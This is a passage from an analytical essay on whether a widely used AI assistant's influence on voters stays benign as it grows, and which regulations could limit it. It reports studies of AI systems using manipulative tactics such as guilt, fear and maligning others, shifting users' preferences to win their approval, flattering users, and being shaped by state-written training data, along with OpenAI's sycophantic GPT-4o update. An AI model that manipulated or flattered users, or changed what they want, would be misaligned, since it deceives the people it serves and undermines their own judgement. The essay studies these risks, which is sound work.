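This has to exceed 0.5 + 0.5 × *s* to show that *v* is above one half. If *s* is 0.01, as with stealthy arguments over eight weeks, the threshold is 50.5%. If every opponent had an open conversation that worked as well as those in Kalla's experiment, *s* would be 0.21 and the threshold would rise to 60.5%. Nobody knows what *s* would be for years of daily use. A high threshold could block a lean that 58% of people sincerely wanted, and the country would lose the 400 lives a year.

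A third option is to have a random sample of citizens stop using the assistant for some months, hear from both the company and the farmers' union, and then decide. Since most of the effect of a single conversation fades within a year, a break might remove much of the influence. Opinions formed over many years may last longer, and the assistant could still influence panel members through their families, who would keep asking it what to cook.

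## Does a benign goal stay benign as reach grows?

Suppose the citizens' panel hears both sides and approves the lean towards lentils. It has approved the company's published aims, but the assistant's behaviour could stop matching them. The assistant may use methods the company never intended. It may change what its users want and then count their satisfaction as proof that it has helped them. Outsiders may learn to shape its answers for their own purposes. The company may also get a new owner, new aims or a new way to make money. The first three can happen even if everyone at the company remains sincere.

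### Bad methods in a good cause

A campaign manager can tell her volunteers to win votes without lying, and one of them may still try to guilt a pensioner into giving her vote by asking what her late husband would think of her. Language models learn from text in which people use tactics like this on each other, so a model pursuing a goal may use them too.

Google DeepMind tested this with Gemini 3 Pro. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* reports nine experiments with 10,101 people in the United Kingdom, the United States and India. Some participants discussed a public policy, an investment or a food supplement with the model, which had a hidden goal, such as persuading them to support the policy. With one group, the model had instructions to use manipulative tactics. With another, it had instructions not to invent misinformation or deceive anyone. A third group read one-sided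 cards instead of talking to the model.

A second AI model then searched the policy conversations for eight tactics, including appeals to fear and guilt, maligning other people, and false urgency. It found at least one in 30.3% of responses when the instructions were to manipulate, and in 8.8% when the instructions were not to deceive. Each conversation had at least five exchanges. At the 8.8% rate, about 37% of five-response conversations would contain at least one tactic if the tactics were spread at random (1 − 0.912⁵ ≈ 0.37). They probably cluster, which would make the share smaller. At the same 8.8% rate, if the assistant in the case gave each of 40 million voters one answer about the meat tax, about 3.5 million would get a manipulative one.

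Whenever people talked to the model in these experiments, it had a hidden goal, so the results don't show how much of the 8.8% came from that goal. An instruction not to deceive doesn't rule out appeals to guilt or fear, so a company that explicitly prohibited those tactics might get a lower rate.

On public policy, the model instructed to manipulate was not clearly more persuasive than the one without those instructions, though it did have an advantage on some measures in conversations about investments and supplements. A sincere company could therefore try to train out the manipulative tactics without expecting to lose many votes. But a company that judged its assistant only by results might never notice the tactics, because the results would look much the same with or without them.

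Keeping whatever worked would not remove manipulative tactics either. People were less likely to change their minds when the model appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to when it cast doubt on their surroundings or maligned others. A company following this rule might stop its assistant from making users feel guilty about pigs but let it keep speaking ill of farmers. These correlations were exploratory, and the model may have turned to guilt mainly with people who were already resisting.

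Growth also brings an AI into countries and subjects where its effects may differ. In 22 of 24 comparisons, participants in India responded differently from those in the United Kingdom or the United States, and success in one subject did not predict success in another. A company that had tested its assistant's advice on supper in Britain would know little about how its advice on saving affected people in India.

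### Changing what people want

An AI can also fail a user through gentle methods that leave the user delighted. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) imagine a user, Alice, who asks her AI assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later requests for unhealthy food. If its developers trained it to maximise her future satisfaction, it may have learned that soothing her worries about her health works better than encouraging her to eat well. Alice then eats badly without guilt and is truly satisfied, but she might have been horrified by this outcome when she first asked for help.

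A simpler example shows how the arithmetic can favour this. An AI system can show a man called Bob conspiracy theories or leave him alone. Bob doesn't want to see them, so the first one scores −100. But it also turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and the next one scores +100 because he now wants it. If leaving him alone scores zero, the system has made up its loss after two steps and is ahead after three. Whether it has done well depends on whose wants we use to score it:

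| Whose wants score each step | Score for three steps of conspiracy theories |
|---|---|
| Bob's at the time of each step | −100 + 100 + 100 = +100 |
| Bob's before he changed | −300 |
| Bob's after he changed | +300 |

Carroll and colleagues argue that systems that recommend posts or videos often use something close to the first method, since they count each click when it happens. Chatbot training is usually closer to the last method, because people rate an answer after reading it, when it may already have influenced them.

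Using the earlier Bob as the judge would have protected him. But if he had already been a conspiracy theorist when the scoring began, the system would have tried to keep him one, and to win him back if he lost interest. Similarly, an assistant that followed its users' original wishes would keep recommending sausages to people who had started to worry about their hearts, which is a small version of lock-in.

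The later Bob seems a worse judge, because any influence that succeeds gets his approval. Yet we often accept this kind of approval. A girl may hate her first year of piano lessons, come to love playing, and thank her parents for making her practise. Her scores could be identical to Bob's. Carroll and colleagues say of their own example that a different story with the same numbers can make the influence seem desirable. So a system can't use the scores alone to distinguish educating someone from corrupting him.

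Developers could instead stop the system from planning far ahead. If it plans for only two steps, converting Bob breaks even. But a system that plans only one step ahead has a reason to offer clickbait, which gets a click now and loses trust later. Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways of scoring a system and find a flaw in each. The most cautious allows only behaviour that every version of the person would like at least as much as having no system. A user who wants lower cholesterol might prefer the system's lean towards lentils both before and after it changed her tastes, but a user who had never thought about animals might not, since her earlier self would rather have had the beef. In Bob's case, this rule doesn't allow the system to do anything.

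These are toy examples built to show that such failures are possible, so we can't infer from them how often real systems change people in this way or whether users reward it.

### What users reward

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examines 1.5 million conversations that people had with Anthropic's Claude during a week in December 2025. Anthropic led the study and used its own AI models to classify the conversations so that no one had to read them. The study looked for conversations that could lead a user to hold false beliefs, make value judgements that weren't really her own, or act against her values. The researchers call this disempowerment and warn that an AI can cause it by replacing the user's values with its own, "however well-intentioned" it is.

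The most common severe risk, that of distorted beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. At that rate, an assistant that talked once a week with each of 40 million voters would have about 30,000 such conversations a week. Flattering agreement was a more common cause of this risk than invented facts. Moderate or severe risks of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in fewer than 1% of those about software development.

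Sharma and colleagues also examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Those with a moderate or severe risk got a higher share of thumbs-up than average. The share was well below average when a conversation contained signs, often including regret, that the user had actually acted against her values, but above average when it contained signs that she had come to believe something false. Like Bob after his conversion, these users didn't know that anything had gone wrong.

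The ratings come only from people who chose to give them, and each covers a whole conversation, so a user may have been thanking Claude for something else. Nobody knows how the same people would have rated a less flattering reply. Sharma and colleagues also tested a preference model, which developers train to predict which answers people prefer. They used it to choose among up to 32 answers to each of 360 prompts designed to lead an assistant to take over someone's judgement. Its choices had little effect on the rate of disempowering answers, whereas choosing by raw ratings might have raised it.

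### Other people's purposes

An assistant that millions of people consult is also worth influencing. Run for Something, a group that supports progressive candidates in the United States, has built a tool called CampSight that tracks what chatbots say about these candidates. The group developed it after trying to find out what ChatGPT was saying about some 400 candidates it had endorsed, according to WTOP's *How AI is starting to influence political campaigns* (2026).

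Marketplace's *Candidates campaign for AI attention* describes a candidate for a transit board near Denver who found that chatbots didn't recognise his race, and that some said the office wasn't real. He posted a profile on Ballotpedia, a website about elections, and got profiles for his opponents too, so that the site would list the race. This is hard to object to, because voters who asked about the race could then get an answer. But a candidate who wanted to hide a scandal could use the same method. Tim Chambers, a political consultant, told Marketplace that candidates need to appear in the places chatbots learn from, such as Wikipedia, Reddit and Common Crawl, a huge archive of web pages.

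These reports show that campaigns are trying to influence chatbots, but they don't measure how much these efforts change the answers, let alone votes. The audience campaigns could reach this way may be fairly large. NOTUS's *Democrats Are Getting Some Answers to Their Chatbot Problem​s* cites an estimate that chatbots receive 650,000 questions about politics a week, though the estimate comes from an AI-marketing platform that has an interest in a high number.

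The evidence about governments is stronger. In *State media control influences large language models* (*Nature*, 2026), Waight, Yang and colleagues traced how text that the Chinese state had written or selected gets into AI models. In a large public collection of training text, 1.64% of the Chinese-language documents shared long passages with such material, about 41 times the number of documents that came from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned political leaders and institutions, the share ranged from about 3% to 24%. Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so a developer who excluded those sites would miss most of the copies.

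To see whether this matters, Waight and colleagues further trained Llama 2, an open model, on newspaper articles scripted by the state. After 6,400 articles, almost 80% of its answers to questions in Chinese were more favourable to the Chinese government than the original model's. They then asked GPT-3.5 the same political questions in Chinese and in English. Research assistants who compared the answers without knowing which was which judged the Chinese-language answer more favourable to the government 75.3% of the time. On questions that weren't about China, they did so no more often than chance. Tests in 37 other countries found a similar pattern, in which the less free a country's press was, the more asking in the national language shifted answers in its government's favour.

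Some of this evidence is correlational, and nobody outside the companies knows exactly what their models learned from. The study also measured the models' answers but not what readers came to believe. Waight and colleagues think the influence has so far been indirect and unintentional, since governments wrote most of this material to sway people. They worry that governments now have a reason to write for the models as well.

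Benign institutions can also influence what models say. In a smaller test with public information about vaccine schedules, Waight and colleagues found signs that health authorities do. In the case, a meat-packers' association could publish thousands of free web pages about jobs in the cattle villages, while the best studies of processed meat sat behind paywalls. The next version of the assistant might then tell voters more about jobs and less about cancer, even though the company's aims hadn't changed. The association would have little reason to do this if the assistant had only 10,000 users.

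### When the company changes

In 1998, while still at Stanford, the founders of Google wrote that search engines funded by advertising would be biased towards the advertisers. Google began selling advertisements two years later. The founders could have been sincere in 1998 and still made this change, because the company needed an income and advertising provided it.

The company in the case may face similar pressure. If its arrangement changes, users who learned to trust its assistant under the old one will probably keep trusting it for some time. Even if the chance of a significant change were only 5% a year, the chance of at least one in ten years would be about 40% (1 − 0.95¹⁰). A larger audience might make such a change more likely by making the company more attractive to advertisers and buyers.

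A company can also change what it rewards without changing its stated goal. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model that then powered ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update made the model noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI blamed a combination of changes that had each looked beneficial. One was a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened the main signal that had kept sycophancy in check.

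OpenAI's automated tests generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released the update anyway because users had responded well. The rollout finished on a Friday. By Sunday it was clear something was wrong, and on Monday OpenAI began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

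OpenAI's published goals already discouraged sycophancy. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at the company, told Fortune (2025) that it had released a model that "so clearly has different goals than they want for it". The episode also shows that the failures can combine, since the new signal came from the people the model was flattering.

### What audits and published goals can catch

Defenders of the company can reply that it can publish detailed goals for the assistant and that independent auditors can check whether the assistant keeps to them.

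This should work best against manipulative methods. Auditors could count guilt trips and false urgency much as Google DeepMind did, provided they tested the assistant in every country where people use it and on every subject they use it for. They would also need to test it with real people, because when the DeepMind researchers had AI-generated participants talk to the model, it used manipulative tactics more often than it did with humans.

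Published goals are most useful when a company departs from them. Adler could call the GPT-4o update a mistake by OpenAI's own standards because the company had published them. But OpenAI's release process had no test for sycophancy, and the company concluded afterwards that "stating our goals isn't enough on its own". Evidence was also hard for outsiders to get. A hacker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have tricked the model into revealing its hidden instructions, then compared them with the ones in use after the rollback.

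Having so many users may have helped OpenAI discover the problem quickly, since anyone could notice flattery in their own conversation. A slightly stronger lean towards lentils would be much harder to notice, so auditors would have to count recommendations across many conversations. And if a new owner changed the published goals along with the assistant, auditors would find it doing what the company said it would. They could detect the change by comparing the new goals with a copy of the old ones, but that wouldn't give anyone the power to reverse it.

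Auditors can catch some attempts by outsiders to shape the answers. Waight and colleagues in effect ran such an audit by asking the same questions in two languages, but they knew what to look for and could compare answers across the languages. If the meat-packers' association and its critics all wrote in the same language, auditors would need another standard for how much an answer should say about jobs. Published goals would help less here, because the company would still sincerely hold them. Even the company's own instructions can have effects that their wording doesn't reveal, as the line about mainstream narratives in Grok's instructions did.

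Audits are weakest when an assistant changes what people want. Ratings, renewals and users' reports of its benefits all come from people it has already influenced. Auditors could instead record what new users want before they start, then compare them some years later with similar people who never used the assistant. This comparison gets harder as the assistant spreads, and it is impossible in the invented country, where every voter uses it. Even a perfect comparison would show only that the assistant had made people care more about animals. The company and the cattle farmer would still disagree about whether that was a failure.

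## What limits exist, what triggers them, and who sets them

An auditor who finds that the assistant leans further towards lentils than it did last year can publish the finding. To make the company do anything about it, somebody needs a rule and the power to enforce it. Such rules exist, though nobody wrote them with recipes in mind. They differ mainly in what triggers them:

| Trigger | Examples | Who set them |
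|---|---|---|
| Methods and their effects | The ban on manipulative techniques in the EU's AI Act | EU legislators |
| Capability | The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models; Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework | Experts chosen by the EU; the developer |
| Reach | The EU's Digital Services Act; China's rules on human-like AI services | EU legislators; Chinese regulators |
| Topic | Anthropic's constitution; OpenAI's Model Spec; a US order on federal purchasing | The developers; the US president |

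Suppose the invented country belongs to the European Union, so that EU law applies to the company.

### Whether good intentions are a defence

Article 5 of the AI Act has prohibited some manipulative AI systems since 2 February 2025. The European Commission's *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* break the ban down into four conditions, all of which must hold:

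1. Somebody has put the system on the market or into use.
2. It uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
3. These materially distort people's behaviour, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
4. The result causes significant harm to those people or to others, or is reasonably likely to.

Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The guidelines aren't binding (Radel-Cormann, 2025, *Prohibited AI practices*), but they show how the Commission interprets the law.

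The Act covers techniques that have either the objective or the effect of distorting behaviour, so a regulator doesn't have to prove that anyone intended the effect. The Commission notes that a system can learn manipulative techniques from its training text, or because people rate them highly. In one of its examples, a provider offers a well-being chatbot to help users live healthily. If the chatbot exploits some users' vulnerabilities and gets them to exercise without rest or water, and a heart attack is a foreseeable result, the ban applies even though the provider never intended this. However, the Commission wouldn't treat manipulative behaviour as purposeful if it was incidental and the provider had taken appropriate steps against significant harm.

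A good outcome matters much more. In another of the Commission's examples, a therapeutic chatbot uses subliminal techniques to get people to stop smoking. The ban doesn't cover it, because the discomfort of quitting is temporary and the health benefits outweigh it. By the same reasoning, the company could probably steer people towards lentils covertly without breaking Article 5, since lentils do nobody significant harm. The Act therefore tolerates a manipulative technique if the results are good enough, which should seem odd to someone who judges influence only by its methods.

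The referendum case is harder to classify. The Commission says the smoking chatbot makes no hidden attempt to influence people beyond promoting healthy habits, and slipping in arguments for a meat tax would go beyond that. The Commission also borrows from EU consumer law, under which even accurate information can mislead if a trader presents it in a way that distorts the customer's decision. That might cover an assistant that mentions only three of the ten good points against the tax. Anyone with grounds to suspect a violation may complain to the national authority, so the cattle farmer could do so and argue that the voters' distorted decisions will cost her village its income.

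She would probably lose. The Commission excludes minor influence from the ban and wants the ban read narrowly because the fines are so high. It considers how many people a practice harms, but it also requires the effects on individuals to be material in each case. In the notation from the start, the ban responds to a large *m*. A slight push in the same direction on 40 million people can decide a vote even if the effect on each person is too small to count as material.

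The explanation and the switch that consent seemed to require would further strengthen the company's position with the regulator. The Commission describes lawful persuasion as transparent about the system's objectives and respectful of the user's ability to judge for herself. It even accepts subliminal techniques in a language course if the learner knows what they are and has freely agreed to them.

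### Rules about what a model could do

Developers can test how well a model manipulates people before anyone uses it. The AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", and a voluntary code of practice offers one way to comply. The code's *Safety and Security Chapter* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) requires every signatory to examine four risks: harmful manipulation, dangerous weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control over AI. It defines harmful manipulation as the strategic distortion of behaviour or beliefs by targeting large populations or powerful decision-makers through persuasion, deception or personalised targeting. Signatories must decide beforehand how much of this risk is acceptable and hold back any model that exceeds that level.

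This is one of the few rules to mention persuasion of large populations as a danger in its own right, but few companies fall under it. The drafters assumed that only about 5 to 15 providers would face these duties, according to their statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu. If the company in the case had built its assistant on another firm's model, the duties would mostly fall on that firm, which might not know that the assistant favours lentils. The word "strategic" also fits a planned campaign better than a lean that came from the training text. The European Partnership for Democracy has criticised the definition as too abstract, and its *Democracy and Electoral Processes GPAI comment* (2025) asks for a list of concrete threats, such as personalised political advertisements, deepfake messages and synthetic phone calls that discourage people from voting. Such a list would be easier to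 test against, but a sincere company whose assistant gives supper advice does none of these things.

Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework in September 2025. A model reaches the threshold if it could systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, to the point where one could reasonably expect severe additional harm. Before releasing such a model, DeepMind has to satisfy itself that its safeguards are adequate. Kalla's stealthy chatbot would be far below this threshold. A model as persuasive as the one in the study's open conversations might reach it, depending on what DeepMind counts as substantial and severe.

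OpenAI, by contrast, dropped persuasion from its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. The first version, from December 2023, had tracked it as one of four dangerous capabilities. The highest level described a model that could convince almost anyone to act against their own natural interest, and OpenAI promised not to release a model that still scored "high" with safeguards in place. When it dropped the category, OpenAI explained that the framework was for severe harm, meaning thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, and that persuasion didn't meet its criteria. It said it would rely on its rules against political manipulation and on investigating misuse, and that many of the problems needed society-wide solutions.

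OpenAI's explanation for dropping the persuasion category is coherent, since a framework designed for catastrophes may be the wrong place to deal with influence that kills nobody, such as helping a meat tax pass by 200,000 votes. But dropping the category also removed a commitment to measure persuasion before release and act on the result. The misuse that OpenAI investigates comes mostly from customers with a political plan, such as the people behind influence operations, but an assistant with its own lean can influence users without such a customer.

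Most of these commitments are voluntary. Bengio and colleagues counted 12 companies that published or updated a safety framework in 2025, and found that only a few jurisdictions were turning such practices into law. Capability is also an awkward trigger for limits on influence over a population, because a test of a model's skill doesn't measure how many people use it. Such a trigger would apply to a highly persuasive model with no users but not to a mediocre persuader with 40 million regular users.

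### Rules that start at a number of users

The Digital Services Act, the EU's rulebook for online platforms, places extra duties on services with more than 45 million average monthly users in the EU, roughly a tenth of its population, once the Commission designates them. On 31 August 2026, the Commission designated ChatGPT, the first AI chatbot on the list (Hajdari, 2026, *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules*). ChatGPT had 159 million monthly users over the six months to March 2026, according to The Next Web's *ChatGPT becomes the first AI chatbot designated under the DSA* (2026).

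The European Commission had to decide what kind of service ChatGPT was because the Digital Services Act predates it. Lorente and Gardhouse (2026) had argued that it was a hybrid of search engine and platform, because it searches the web and also stores what users give it, including the custom versions they build. The Commission also called it a hybrid, but designated it as a very large search engine. National Law Review's *European Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, and Roblox Under the Digital Services Act* (2026) reports that OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply. It will have to assess and reduce systemic risks, including those to elections, public security and users' mental well-being. Independent auditors will check its work, and the Commission and Ireland's media regulator will supervise OpenAI together.

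For the pluralist and the cattle farmer, this is the most promising existing law. A company under these duties has to consider how its service affects public debate, even if it has deceived nobody and did not intend to influence that debate. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) argue in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* that the assessment should cover how ChatGPT selects, ranks and cites its sources, since these choices affect the information that millions of people see. How to order a list of recipes is a similar choice.

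The 40 million voters in the case fall five million short of the Act's threshold, so the company could influence the entire electorate without reaching it, unless children or foreigners also used the assistant. The Act counts users across the whole Union instead of measuring a service's share of any one country. An assistant that everybody in Portugal, Denmark and Ireland used would have only about 22 million users. A service that reached a tenth of each member state would be close to designation, even though it could hardly swing a vote in any of them.

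It is also unclear how much of ChatGPT the designation covers. Vermeulen and Lemoine point out that the user count refers to its search function, and that most people's chats don't necessarily involve a web search. Someone who asks what to cook for four, for example, may well get an answer without one. Vermeulen and Lemoine think the chat function may count as a "related system" that OpenAI has to assess anyway, but nobody has settled this.

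Finally, each company writes its own risk assessment. X has produced three annual reports under the Digital Services Act, and Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, found that none of them treated Grok as a potential risk, although Grok is built into the platform. Users had meanwhile made Grok undress real people in photographs, including children. A company that can leave out such an obvious risk could easily leave out a subtle one, such as an AI's mild preference for lentils. Homeland Security Newswire's *AI Tools That Can Steer Public Opinion Fall Outside Current Regulation* (2026), discussing the Oxford-led study of AI-edited posts, says that neither the AI Act nor the Digital Services Act directly addresses small shifts that add up across a network.

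China sets its thresholds far lower. Its internet regulator published draft rules on human-like AI services in December 2025, and the rules took effect in July 2026. The draft required providers to conduct a security assessment and report it to the authorities once they had a million registered users or 100,000 monthly users. It also banned using emotional traps to lure people into unreasonable decisions, and required a reminder to take a break after two hours of continuous use. But it covered only services that imitate a human personality and engage users emotionally, so a businesslike assistant might not need an assessment even if it advised a whole country on what to eat.

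### Rules for contested subjects

Some developers tell their models to hold back on certain subjects. Anthropic's January 2026 constitution, which describes how its Claude models should behave, says that Claude, like a judge, mediator or civil servant, should by default give balanced information on contested political questions and not volunteer its own opinions, though it should still say plainly what the evidence shows. This is partly because Claude talks with so many people that nudging them towards its views could affect society far more than one person doing the same. OpenAI's Model Spec, the equivalent document for its models, forbids an assistant from pursuing its own agenda by steering users, including through selective emphasis or leaving out viewpoints.

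An assistant that followed either document would give both sides of the meat tax debate to anyone who asked. But a list of recipes doesn't look like a contested political question, so a model trained to be reticent about politics might put lentil recipes first every night for years, with no instruction to stop. The Model Spec's language on selective emphasis is more relevant, but the aim in this case is the company's, and the company would decide whether to adopt such a rule at all. Anthropic also lets businesses that build products on Claude adjust some of its defaults.

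The AI Act also has a trigger of this sort. Its list of high-risk uses includes systems intended to influence the outcome of an election or referendum, or how people vote. Their providers will have to manage risks, keep records and arrange human oversight, though these duties do not apply yet. Here the company's purpose does matter. A feature launched to invite opponents of the tax to an open conversation would probably be on the list, but the supper advice probably wouldn't be, even if it happened to move just as many votes.

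In the United States, President Trump's July 2025 order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* requires federal agencies to buy only language models that are truth-seeking and ideologically neutral. Developers may not intentionally build partisan or ideological judgements into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily find out about them. Unlike the EU's ban in Article 5, which can apply to an accidental lean, the order restricts only deliberate ones, and it can allow even those if they are disclosed, whatever their effects. A company could perhaps sell the lentil assistant to a federal agency if it published its aims and the assistant's instructions. The order also applies only to government purchases, so it doesn't restrict what people use at home.

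### What the evidence says about each restraint

Once a limit is triggered, someone has to decide what the company must do. The cheapest option is to have the assistant restrain itself, which also applies in private conversations that no inspector will see. The evidence that this works is mixed. Instructing AI to be truthful made it much less effective at promoting conspiracy theories, but Google DeepMind's model still used some manipulative tactics when its instructions forbade deception.

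Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *SpecEval*, tested more broadly whether models obey their developers' published rules. They took 118 rules from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, had an AI write 20 test prompts for each, gave the prompts to 16 models and had other models judge the answers. To be fair to the developers, they also looked at the results when each company's own model judged its answers against its own rules. Anthropic's model complied 82% of the time, OpenAI's 76% and Google's 64%. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 did worse on avoiding political manipulation than its own average.

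These models and some of the rules are now old, and the researchers deliberately included prompts likely to cause trouble. The judges could also be too literal. One of OpenAI's rules limited models to generic advice in an emergency, so the judges marked models down for explaining how to perform CPR. Still, a regulator who relied only on a company's published rules would miss many breaches of them.

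Legislators seem to prefer disclosure to other restraints. Article 50 of the AI Act requires chatbots to tell people that they are talking to an AI, but doesn't require them to show people their instructions. In Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment, showing people the instructions made a difference, but telling them that they were talking to an AI did not.

Article 50 also requires providers to mark AI-generated content in a machine-readable way. OpenAI has begun to add an invisible statistical signal to the text that ChatGPT writes for users in the EU, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Штрафи до 15 млн євро*. Its detector finds the signal in 95% of passages of about 400 tokens (words or word fragments). The rate is about 80% for messages of up to 200 tokens, and it can fall to 17% if someone paraphrases heavily or replaces a quarter of the words. Only approved researchers and expert organisations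 can use the detector for now. A voter could not check whether ChatGPT helped write her neighbour's post about the meat tax, but researchers could estimate how much of the public debate one assistant had helped write. That would help them measure correlated influence, which they have mostly had to study through simulations.

One good experiment supports capping the speed or length of an AI's answers. In it, a cap eliminated AI's lead over coached debaters. A cap is also neutral between views, because officials can enforce it without judging what the AI says. But it removes true information as well as false, and some questions, such as how to fill in a complicated tax form, need long answers. Lawmakers could limit the cap to political conversations, though they would then have to define those. A cap also wouldn't reduce the influence of advice that is already short, such as a suggestion to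 have lentils for supper.

Having several competing assistants helps if they lean in different directions. Suppose three assistants share the electorate equally, and each can slip in arguments that make one in 100 of the people who disagree switch sides. If only one does this, in favour of the meat tax, about 67,000 votes move instead of 200,000. If all three do it and each picks its side at random, there is a three in four chance that they split two against one, and the net gain is again about 67,000 votes. But if all three favour the tax, 200,000 votes move and competition has not reduced the effect. The study of AI-edited posts suggests that a shared lean is a real danger, though Grok's slant on abortion was an exception.

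Outside audits have a longer record, though not with chatbots. The Digital Services Act requires one every year. In the latest round, FTI Consulting found for the second year in a row that Pornhub, which refuses to introduce site-wide age checks, had failed to comply with its duty to protect minors, according to Scott and Jahangir (2026) in *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports*. An auditor can report such a failure, but only a regulator can make a company change. Scott and Jahangir add that these reports assess companies against the risks listed in the law and don't show whether users are safe.

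Audits would improve if outsiders could collect evidence. Under the Act, approved researchers can request data from designated services to study systemic risks, and other researchers can use whatever is publicly accessible. Vermeulen and Lemoine report that the campaign group AlgorithmWatch is already using this right to investigate whether Google's AI summaries take readers away from news sites. Researchers could study the lentil assistant this way if it were designated. But its most important data would be private conversations, and a study that exposed what people had confided about their health would itself do harm.

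A limit can also be set to expire unless lawmakers renew it, so its supporters have to make the case for it again. Britain has long done this with the law that provides for military discipline, which now expires after five years unless Parliament passes a new one. By contrast, the European Commission has to evaluate the Digital Services Act and aims to finish by November 2027, according to The Brussels Times' *EU seeks public input on key digital law amid mixed outcomes* (2026), but the Act stays in force if nobody acts on the result. The case for expiry is unusually strong for AI because the evidence dates so quickly. A cap based on the models of 2026 might be pointless or far too weak by 2030.

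Nobody has tested sunset clauses on AI, and experience elsewhere gives some reason for doubt. Renewal can become routine. In 2008 the US Congress put an expiry date on its law on the surveillance of foreigners' communications, then renewed the law in 2012, 2018 and 2024 despite fierce criticism. A law can also lapse, because a rich company that opposes it needs to win only one renewal vote.

### Whoever limits influence gains some

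Restraining the assistant requires somebody to decide which answers lean too far, and that person can then change what 40 million voters read by giving orders to a single company. A government that wanted the meat tax to fail could call the lentils' place on the list manipulative and have them moved down. It could treat an answer about police violence the same way. Censors once had to deal with newspapers and printers one at a time, but this government would need to send only one letter. Because the government also has police, courts and tax inspectors, which the company does not, someone who worries about domination might well prefer to be under the company's power.

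Governments have already shown some interest in using AI rules to favour their own views. China's draft rules protected users from emotional traps, but they also banned content that endangered national security or honour, and told providers to use training data that reflected "core socialist values". A regulator could check for both in the same security assessment. The American order sounds neutral, yet the one ideology it condemns by name is diversity, equity and inclusion, which the president opposes. Foreign governments can also pressure the regulator. Vergnolle describes intense pressure from the US administration on the EU to scale back enforcement of the Digital Services Act.

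One reply is that the rules should be neutral between views. A legislator can test a proposed rule by imagining it applied to a company whose assistant lists beef first instead of lentils. "Assistants may not argue for either side of a referendum unless the user asks" passes this test, as do caps on length and a duty to publish instructions. "Assistants may not discourage traditional diets" fails it. The test rules out the crudest abuses, but officials can still enforce a neutral rule selectively, by investigating the company that favours lentils and ignoring the one that favours beef. Someone also has to decide what counts as arguing for a side, and since complete neutrality is impossible, a hostile official will always be able to find some bias. A ban on arguing may also favour the status quo, because people who want a change usually have more to explain.

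Another reply is to give the power to an independent body, as many countries do with elections and broadcasting. Courts can review its decisions, and its members can serve fixed terms that don't end when the government changes. But somebody has to appoint the members, and after 2010 Hungary's governing party filled every seat on the Media Council, which was independent on paper. The Commission, the main supervisor under the Digital Services Act, also proposes the EU's laws and has political aims of its own. Even an independent body that worked perfectly would raise the cattle farmer's complaint again, because she didn't elect it either.

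It would be safer to give such a body powers that are hard to use for promoting particular choices. It might be able to order the company to shuffle its recipes, publish its instructions or let researchers in, but it could never order the company to recommend a particular dish or defend a particular policy. Ordering a shuffle gives an official little influence over what people eat. Even these powers can hurt a company whose answers annoy the government, since investigations are expensive and frightening.

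Regulators could avoid judging content altogether by limiting concentration. German broadcasting law already presumes that a company has too much power over opinion if its television channels attract 30% of the annual audience, whatever they broadcast. A similar rule for assistants would immediately cover the invented country's company, even though it has fewer than 45 million users, and nobody would have to read a recipe to apply it. The rule would also make it harder for the government to suppress an answer, because officials would have to pressure several companies, any of which might refuse or tell the newspapers.

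A limit on concentration also has problems. It does nothing about a lean that all the assistants share, and officials might break up a company that criticized them while finding reasons to spare a friendly one. Some users would have to give up the assistant they liked best. If the smaller companies' assistants gave worse medical advice, some people might die as a result, and the defender of benevolent steering would want those deaths counted alongside the 400 lives a year.

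Leaving the company unrestrained wouldn't stop the state from influencing its AI either. Even without a law on AI influence, a government can threaten the company with a tax investigation or offer it a large contract. If one assistant advises the whole electorate, the government has to sway only one company.
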